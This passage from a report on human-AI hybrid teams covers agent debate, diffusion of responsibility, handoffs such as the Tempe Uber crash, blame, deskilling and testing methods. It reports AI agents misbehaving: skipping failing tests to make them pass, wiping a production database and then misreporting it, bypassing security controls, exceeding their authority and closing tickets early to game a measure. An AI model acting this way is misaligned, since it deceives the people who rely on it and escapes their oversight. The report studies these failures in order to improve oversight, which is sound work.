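In most of the debates, the moderator was supposed to choose an answer only if the agents had failed to agree by the last round. Other debates had an active supervisor agent that asked questions and gave guidance. Adding this supervisor made groups switch answers less often but did not significantly reduce wrong answers. On two sets of questions that required facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve those documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

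Pitre and colleagues did not test human moderators. A person who read only the agents' messages would have the same information as the moderating agent, some of it misleading. By the last round, agents reported an average confidence of 93% in debates that ended correctly and 89% in those that did not. A person would be more likely to help by getting evidence from outside the debate, such as by calling the supplier or testing the valve.

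Even then, a human moderator would need to know which debates to examine. Pitre and colleagues built a program that predicts when agents are about to agree too early, using only their answers and stated confidence. It detected 69% of these cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. That 60% is a modest improvement on choosing debates at random, since 44% of the test debates had the problem.

### When no agent checks the whole

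A team can also fail when every agent does its own part well but none checks the combined result. None of the six failure modes quite covers this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied it by comparing a single coding agent with a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight coders, that all ran on the same model.

In their main experiment, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the required 27 while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445.

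The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. More capable models do not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

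Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the records and noted whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, but only 4 points more after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The behaviours were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the whole difference.

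The researchers then tried several changes to the team:

- Naming a safety lead: the project manager gave one of the eight coders responsibility for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file.
- Writing a safety document: the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.
- Sharing responsibility: every coder was told to fix any safety problem they saw.
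- Escalating concerns: coders had to report safety problems to the project manager, who decided what to do.
- Reviewing each part: another agent had to approve a coder's work before it counted as finished.

The safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points, and the document raised it by 15. Using both raised it by 32 and was the only change that worked reliably across models. The lead helped mostly through more testing and fixing, whereas the document seems to have made each coder more cautious. Sharing responsibility, escalating concerns and reviewing each part did not reliably close the gap.

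A safety lead was not always enough. It added 79 points with Mythos Preview but none with Claude Opus 4.1. In the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and document together recovered about two-thirds of the gap. In a third set of tasks, Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, and a lead responsible for ethics raised the team's ethics scores above the single agent's. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

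The lead in these experiments was always an agent. Many human supervisors review separate pieces of the work or wait for an agent to report a concern, which is closer to the arrangements that did not work reliably. Giving these supervisors the title of safety lead would probably change little.

To have the same effect, a human lead would have to test the complete result on real cases without waiting for a report. They would also need the authority to change any part of it, and enough technical skill or help to do so before anyone uses it. A doctor may understand a missed sepsis case better than any coding agent but be unable to run the program. A human lead may also have less time than the agent, which had only one project, because they may have several.

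In the purchasing department, the engineer could fill this role by comparing the complete order, including the seals, quantity and delivery date, with the original request. The engineer would also need the power to stop the order. The agents might then check less themselves because they know the engineer will do it, but the experiments did not test this.

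## Which failures arise only because people are in the team?

Four kinds of failure arise only when a person is in the team. An agent can complete a task in a way its user never wanted. A person can take over work without knowing how far it has got. An organisation can blame a person for an outcome they barely controlled. And supervisors can lose the skills they need to supervise, because agents now do the work that kept those skills in practice. Much of the evidence comes from cars, aircraft and a nuclear power station, whose operators faced these problems long before language-model agents existed.

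### Lost intent

People who delegate a task usually say what they want and leave most of the method open. Suppose a purchasing manager asks for 400 valves at the lowest price, and an agent gets a good price by showing each supplier the others' confidential quotes. The order matches the request, but the manager would have forbidden that method if they had thought of it.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic delegation failure as one in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how to do the task. The definition excludes cases where the agent lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. In one case from the paper's data, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent set the tests to be skipped.

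The researchers collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They listed the types of failure they found in 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed. A model then checked every post against the final list of 23 types in seven groups, and found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Examples |
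|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress; stopping too early |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction; departing from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting that a file has changed when it has not |
| Misjudged authority | 15.7% | Making a serious change without asking; asking when told to go ahead |
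| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding too certain; flattering the user |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Gaming the measure | 1.9% | Closing support tickets before customers confirm a fix |

Some of these, such as an agent looping for hours without progress, would be failures whatever the user expected. The two groups closest to lost intent, which cover instructions and authority, make up 42.5% of the reports. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally and colleagues, whose participants often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded its authority, even if they rated the final result a success. A test that scores only the final result would not detect this regret.

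The percentages are shares of Reddit reports, not failure rates. People are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating, and most of the communities were about coding or running models at home. To see how far the reports matched experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Flattery and excessive apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 people who rated that type had experienced it. Across all 23 types, the Reddit and survey rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

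Asking participants to recall a failure of their own was no more informative. Before seeing any scenarios, only half described a specific failure, and nobody mentioned flattery.

The survey is also limited because only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and they could report only failures they had noticed. Participants expected the most serious failures, including an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. Five of 17 had experienced such a bypass, which could mean that it is fairly uncommon or that it often goes unnoticed.

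Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common lasting remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36%). One participant, whose agent had changed more code than requested, discarded all the agent's changes and made the fix by hand. From then on, the participant stated the limits of each task and inspected the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Clearer instructions help only if agents follow them, and 13% of the Reddit reports describe agents that ignored an explicit one. For limits that a user can state in advance, permissions that the surrounding software enforces are likely to work better. For expectations that nobody thinks to state, Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which the agent previews the whole job before doing it. They did not test this, but their survey gives some reason to expect it to help, because participants who were shown scenarios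 recognised many failures that they had not recalled unaided. The purchasing manager might likewise notice "share competing quotes" in a preview without ever having thought to prohibit it.

### Failed handoffs

A person who takes over from an agent first has to reconstruct the situation. Suppose the agents in the purchasing department stop at 4.40 and ask the manager to choose a supplier before a quote expires at 5.00. The manager needs to know what the agents were trying to achieve, which suppliers have replied, whether an agent has already promised anything, and why the agents rejected the cheapest offer. Some of this information may be spread across several agents' records. The manager has 20 minutes to find facts that an agent working on the order all afternoon would already have in its context.

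Researchers have measured this kind of transfer most closely in cars that drive themselves part of the time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. A driver has to perceive the warning, work out what it means, choose a response, get hands and feet back to the controls, and act. The average time this takes ranges across the studies from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown and were timed from its start.

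Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they heard or felt the warning instead of only seeing it. They were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss judged that less than seven seconds of warning is too short for a fully distracted driver. It also found that drivers given more warning took over more slowly but did it better.

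If an automated system allows only the average time for a person to take control, many people who are occupied with another task will have too little. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people either read a newspaper or monitor the car before resuming control in situations that were not urgent. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in the shortest of those times and more than 500 in the longest. The slowest drivers may have been taking their time because nothing was urgent, but people occupied with another task were slower and their times varied more.

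These figures also measure only the time until a driver first touches the brake, steering wheel or button, which may be before the driver understands what is going on. A manager who clicks "approve" after ten seconds may not yet understand the situation either.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

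| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with the woman now in an attentive driver's normal view | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
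| 0.2 | Ends the pause, but does not brake hard because that could no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No emergency braking | Starts to steer |

The system kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It suppressed hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and to let the operator take control if the danger was real.

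One second might be enough for someone already watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to avoid hitting her. But this operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, so she did not yet know there was a problem when the final pause gave her control.

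The company had made such inattention more likely to be fatal. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and research reviewed by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when failures are rare.

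After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, added cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's braking active. It also phased out the pause. The car now brakes in an emergency even if it can only soften the impact, so road users' safety depends less on a perfect handoff to the driver.

### In charge in name only

The operator in Tempe had working controls but was not watching. Controls can also fail while a supervisor is watching a language-model agent, as happened to the safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her messages.

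An agent's account of events can also mislead the person taking over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a 2025 eWeek report that Replit's coding assistant wiped a production database (the live data a service runs on) and then gave a false account of what had happened. A supervisor who relied on that account would have started the recovery with the wrong facts.

Unlike a car travelling at 45 miles per hour, software agents can often stop and wait, provided the stop control works without their cooperation. The handoff should come early enough for a slow reader and should use the system's records to state the goal, the actions completed, anything half-finished, and the deadline for the person's decision. The driving research supports early, noticeable warnings and a safeguard that keeps working during the transfer. The other recommendations are a reasonable extension of that research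 to work that people read about instead of watching directly.

### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

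One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but engineers had designed the control room and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

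Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the fault was found only after months of inquiry and that the technicians could not have seen it. A sudden, public accident with a visible operator is more likely to produce a moral crumple zone. Her cases illustrate how this happens but not how often. They also concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

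The legal outcome in Tempe partly fits her account. A prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency.

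She is a less clear-cut example than the staff at Three Mile Island, because she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, so she did bear responsibility. The mismatch is that the company had decided how many people sat in the car, whether anybody checked on them and whether the car could brake by itself, but she alone received the criminal penalty.

A log of approvals could make a purchasing manager who clicked "allow" on a fraudulent invoice look more to blame than they were. It wouldn't show that this was the 150th prompt of the day, or that the prompt left out the supplier's new bank details.

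### When two people give different orders

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several people can instruct the same team. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. The plane then stalled. In Elish's account, one pilot pulled his control stick back while the other pushed his forward. The Airbus controls let only one pilot be in command at a time. Moving one stick did not move the other, and neither pilot knew that they were working against each other.

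Suppose the purchasing manager tells the payment agent to hold all spending until the end of the month, and the engineer tells the stock agent to get the valves immediately. Each agent follows its own instruction, so the stock agent orders the valves, the payment agent doesn't pay for them, and both people believe the team has done as they asked.

The cockpit is only an analogy, but it suggests showing conflicting instructions to everyone who gave them before an agent acts on either. The team also needs a rule about who decides what. The engineer might have the last word on specifications and the manager on spending. Uber followed this principle when it returned to two operators. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over in emergencies, while the other handled the remaining duties. Adding another supervisor with the same powers could have made matters worse.

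### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under these rules, but one that buys valves probably would not.

The current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Some the provider builds in, and others it identifies for the organisation using the system to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

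- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

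Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as the National Law Review explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article addresses one cause of moral crumple zones by requiring that overseers have some means of understanding and stopping the system. The operator in Tempe had such means, but they were not enough. Telling supervisors about automation bias may not help much either, because even motivated ones struggle to stay attentive. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who gives one reviewer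 400 decisions a day creates such a context, even if the reviewer can easily stop the system.

Organisations can also match each person's responsibility to what that person can see and change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends choosing overseers who know the work, keeping them separate from anyone who gains from an approval, and not judging them by how much work they get through. The closest experimental support comes from the coding teams that did better with a safety lead, although that lead was itself an agent.

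### Loss of skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, mainly argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that a supervisor needs knowledge of the subject, critical judgement and a grasp of what the agents are doing. People maintain those abilities by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems themselves. Because agents take over that work, experienced people get out of practice, and beginners may never learn enough to notice an error.

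A supervisor's fatigue or loss of skill could also affect the agents themselves. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired or deskilled supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is even harder to scrutinise. This is a possible mechanism, which the paper does not measure in a deployed system.

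The first premise has good support. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers with more skill resolved more of the agent's errors, so a supervisor who lost that skill would probably miss more of them. The evidence that supervising agents causes the loss is weaker. The paper cites studies of deskilling in several fields but gives no figures for how much ability people lost. One study it describes found reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model to write essays. That suggests people do less mental work while they have help, but it does not show that they are unable to do the work later.

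The two junior pilots on Air France Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish notes that lost or undeveloped skill may be a main reason they failed to recover from the stall. But they also faced contradictory alarms in the middle of the night, and a single crash can't show how much each factor contributed. A stronger test would measure how well people work without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Hospitals could run such tests by switching off a diagnostic aid for some examinations and counting what doctors find.

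People may adapt to supervision by developing new skills, as they did with search engines, and several findings suggest this. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already taken over once during an experiment did so faster the next time. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, and they suggested more practical remedies. Participants in the silent-defect experiment resolved more defects in the second round, after seeing their earlier results.

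Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the supervisor has to keep track of its plan while it is under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The Reddit reports lend some support to this. Over 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reported failures to 21%, while the share involving poor use of time and resources grew. A supervisor who had learned in early 2025 to watch for ignored instructions would have been watching for a shrinking share of failures.

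Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different abilities. People can pick up supervisory skills from experience, such as knowing that agents often exaggerate what they have done, but knowing that a caustic cleaner will destroy a valve seal is knowledge of the work. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in the silent-defect experiment, so supervisory skills don't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

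The most direct remedy is for supervisors to keep doing some of the work themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular practice without AI, moving people between assisted and unassisted tasks, and having supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's. The engineer might select the valves for one order a month from the manufacturers' data sheets, then compare the choice with the agents'. This takes time the agents were supposed to save, and Mitchell and her colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They draw on research into automation and human judgement, but do not test whether these practices preserve anyone's skill in a team of agents.

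## Which tests of agent-only systems still work with people in the team?

Tests designed for agents alone can still show how the agents in a hybrid team behave, but most need changes to show how well the whole team works. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends five methods for analysing multi-agent systems. Nobody has tried all five on hybrid teams, so the conclusions below are inferences from studies that involved people.

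| Method | What testers do with agents alone | Verdict for hybrid teams |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the real agents in a virtual environment | Carries over with changes |
| Observational data | Examine actions, messages and results | Carries over with changes |
| Comparison with baselines | Compare the team with a reference, such as one agent | Carries over with changes |
| Red teaming | Create faults and hostile conditions on purpose | Carries over |
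| Capability benchmarks | Score each agent on standard tasks | Fails as a measure of the team |

### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if it measures what the testers intend and gives them a sound basis for their decision. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. The last column shows how a test of the purchasing department could fall short on each.

| Validity | Question | Possible flaw |
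|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | The manager is at the desk for every test order |
| Criterion | Do the results match a trusted standard or later outcomes? | Teams that score well in the test go on to buy valves that don't fit |
| Construct | Does the test measure the quality of interest? | Testers count the manager's clicks as a measure of care |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Volunteers with no money at stake play the manager |
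| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The company drops its second check because the team passed |

Construct validity is a particular problem with people, because it is easy to count their visible effort instead of measuring whether it worked. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers nearly always did some extra checking but fixed fewer than half of the defects. Reid and colleagues recommend combining several methods and investigating any disagreement between the results.

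### Repeating a test with people

Agents can behave differently each time they start from the same situation, so testers repeat each test many times. They can restart an agent with no memory of earlier attempts, but a human manager remembers them, and one who missed a wrong valve will look for another in the next test. A team's score therefore depends partly on when testers measure it. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did better in the second round, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

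With people in the team, each trial also takes up their time. Suppose one version of the purchasing team gets 80% of orders right and another gets 85%. By a standard calculation, testers need about 900 orders per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each order takes half an hour of a manager's time, testing both versions takes about 900 hours of managers' time.

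Giving more orders to the same few managers helps less than it seems to, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. When different managers test each version, this formula estimates how many independent trials the results are worth:

independent trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × r)

Here r measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.1 and ten managers handle 20 orders each, their 200 trials provide as much information as about 69 independent trials (200 ÷ 2.9). Forty managers with five orders each would provide as much as about 143.

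Having every manager try both versions removes much of this problem, but people then carry over what they learn from the first version to the second, as most of the developers who started with ParallelPilot did.

### Simulation

In a simulation, testers can add agents until coordination breaks down or disable a tool halfway through. Reid and colleagues consider simulation the main way to test a multi-agent system before deployment, because agents' behaviour depends on their earlier interactions.

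Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated orders fail and the testers choose a factor of 3, they plan for a 6% failure rate. That factor is hard to choose if the simulation has no realistic manager, because an attentive manager might bring failures below 2% and one who gives conflicting instructions might push them above 6%.

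Testers can still study the agents by replacing the manager with a fixed script, as Wang and colleagues did in their test of when agents should ask questions. But a script leaves out the possibility that a manager misreads a question. Many testers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part.

### A simulated user who can act

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, developed the widely used test τ-bench. A simulated customer asks an airline's or shop's agent for help, and only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone-support tasks in which the customer can act too.

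In these tasks, a simulated user's phone has a fault. The agent has 13 tools, for actions such as looking up the account or enabling roaming. The user has 30, for actions such as reading the status bar or switching off airplane mode. The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to tell the user what to do. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works.

These separate controls also make the simulated user more reliable. When the user switches off airplane mode, software determines what the phone shows next, so the language model doesn't have to invent it. Human reviewers found mistakes by the simulated user in 16% of telephone-support conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively.

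Barres and colleagues also ran the telephone tasks with no user, giving the agent all the tools and a written summary of the problem. Having to work through a user lowered the success rate from about 52% to 34% for GPT-4.1, and from about 67% to 42% for o4-mini. Only the agent working alone had the summary, so part of the drop may reflect the difficulty of finding out what was wrong, which is still part of working with a person.

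Agents also did better when the simulated user was an office administrator comfortable with phones than when it was a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. When the simulated user had no character description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

Newer models have almost solved these tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, and Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telephone tasks, so the low scores from 2025 are out of date. However, a high score shows only that an agent can guide this simulated user.

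### Simulated users compared with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer instead, up to 77.8% of the time.

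Zhou and colleagues found that the simulated users created an "easy mode". They volunteered more details at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Word counts and pattern matching, which are only approximate, showed other differences:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
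| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to imitate the human behaviour they had observed, its score for overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on the agent's success rate over five runs with a simulated user. The simulated average was therefore 50%. The average with people in the United States was similar, at 45.2%, but the results differed more at individual levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this difference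 is probably chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may have been unlucky.

The results also depended on who took part. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user predicted results better for the first group. The model used to simulate the user also mattered. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

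People's judgments of success can differ from the results of automatic checks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. However, some of the people may have been wrong, because a customer who cannot see the shop's database may believe a false report that a refund has gone through. Testers need both measures, since each can reveal errors the other misses.

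A failure detector's accuracy can depend on which model simulates the user. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a detector that looks for unusual text in a conversation. Its score is the probability that it ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. A detector that works in simulation may therefore fail when real customers or managers write half the messages.

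Both comparisons with real people used role-played customers, so they don't show whether a simulated supervisor misses defects or tires as a real one does. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents' ranking holds. This is sensible for comparing agents, but a test of whether supervisors notice errors needs real supervisors throughout, because it measures their attention.

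### Tracing a failure to one member

Observational data include the agents' actions, messages and stored plans. There is often too much for people to read, so testers use a language model to judge it. Reid and colleagues advise checking the model's judgments against those of human readers, and checking again whenever the agents, the task or the judging model changes. The same advice works for hybrid teams, but what the people did is usually recorded in much less detail.

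The gap matters most in failure attribution, tracing a team's failure to one member and one step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

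Later methods do better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2% for the automatically generated teams in the same collection, but the right step in only 29.3% for the one team that people had designed by hand. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection of 12,326 failures, each made by adding one error to a successful run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly solved for the single agents in that collection. Real failures can have several causes, so they may be harder to trace than these planted errors.

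High scores can also mislead. In the data Naagarajan and Streif used, always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those failures happened because the agent gave up, and such failures are labeled near the end by convention. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which success was impossible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed team's failures but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

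Adding a person makes attribution harder in three ways. The most obvious is that the person's reasoning isn't logged. Suppose the stock agent confuses boxes of valves with single valves, and the manager approves the order. The log shows the approval, but the manager may have skipped the quantity, misread it, or decided that extra stock would be useful, or the prompt may have left the quantity out. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

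*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information matters in agent-only teams. With complete records, a method found the right step in 30% of failures. Without the information each agent had received or details of the team's setup, it did so in 17%. A log that contains only the manager's click is at least as incomplete. The organisation could save exactly what the manager saw and ask for a short reason for important decisions. The reasons people give may not be the real causes of their choices, but Reid and colleagues give the same warning about agents' explanations.

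The second difficulty is that testers cannot rerun a person's decision. To find out whether the manager's approval was decisive, they would have to return the manager to 4.40 pm with no memory of what happened next. They can instead give the same order to other managers, which shows how often people in that position approve it. That may be more useful for redesigning the prompt, but it doesn't show what this manager would have done.

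The third concerns the rule for assigning blame. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the stock agent is responsible for the wrong quantity because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker who was responsible for catching a recoverable mistake and missed it, here the manager. In a team where a person approves every order, that person would take the blame under their rule for almost every error that could still be corrected at that point. The rule is reasonable for finding the last missed chance to prevent harm, but using it to measure fault could create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

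One answer is to stop looking for a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several expert explanations of one failure may be valid. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets reviewers name a main cause and contributing causes, which can include the rules, the environment or the test itself. Reid and colleagues (2026) add that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. They also suggest having reviewers reconstruct a finished job from the records, including where someone could have intervened. Testers would measure how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took and which handoffs they missed. This would show, before a serious failure occurs, whether the records are usable.

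### Choosing a baseline

Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent, a human team, the best possible result (if known), and the system's own past performance. For a hybrid team, the essential comparisons are with people alone and agents alone.

These invented results for 200 purchase orders show why both are necessary. Most mistakes cost $50 to put right, but a few cost $5,000.

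| Invented results | People alone | Agents alone | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct orders | 160 (80%) | 184 (92%) | 176 (88%) |
| $50 mistakes | 38 | 12 | 23 |
| $5,000 mistakes | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost of mistakes | $11,900 | $20,600 | $6,150 |

The hybrid team gets more orders right than people alone but fewer than the agents alone. Its manager reviewed everything the agents did and corrected 6 of their 16 mistakes, but also introduced errors into 14 correct orders. A company that compared the hybrid team only with people would not discover that the manager had introduced these errors.

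The hybrid team is, however, the cheapest of the three, at least before paying for the manager's time, because the manager prevented three of the four $5,000 mistakes. The company would probably do better still if the manager reviewed only orders where a serious mistake was possible. Testers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results and count serious mistakes separately from minor ones.

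A fair comparison also needs an agents-only version that can finish the job without a manager, since agents designed to wait for approval would stall if testers only removed the manager. These agents should have any information that the company could reasonably have written down in advance. Otherwise, testers may credit the manager's judgement for an advantage that came from information the agents lacked.

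Past performance is a less reliable baseline when the team includes people. If results improve over six months, the agents may have got better or the manager may have learned their habits. Retesting the agents alone would help show which happened.

### Red teaming and capability benchmarks

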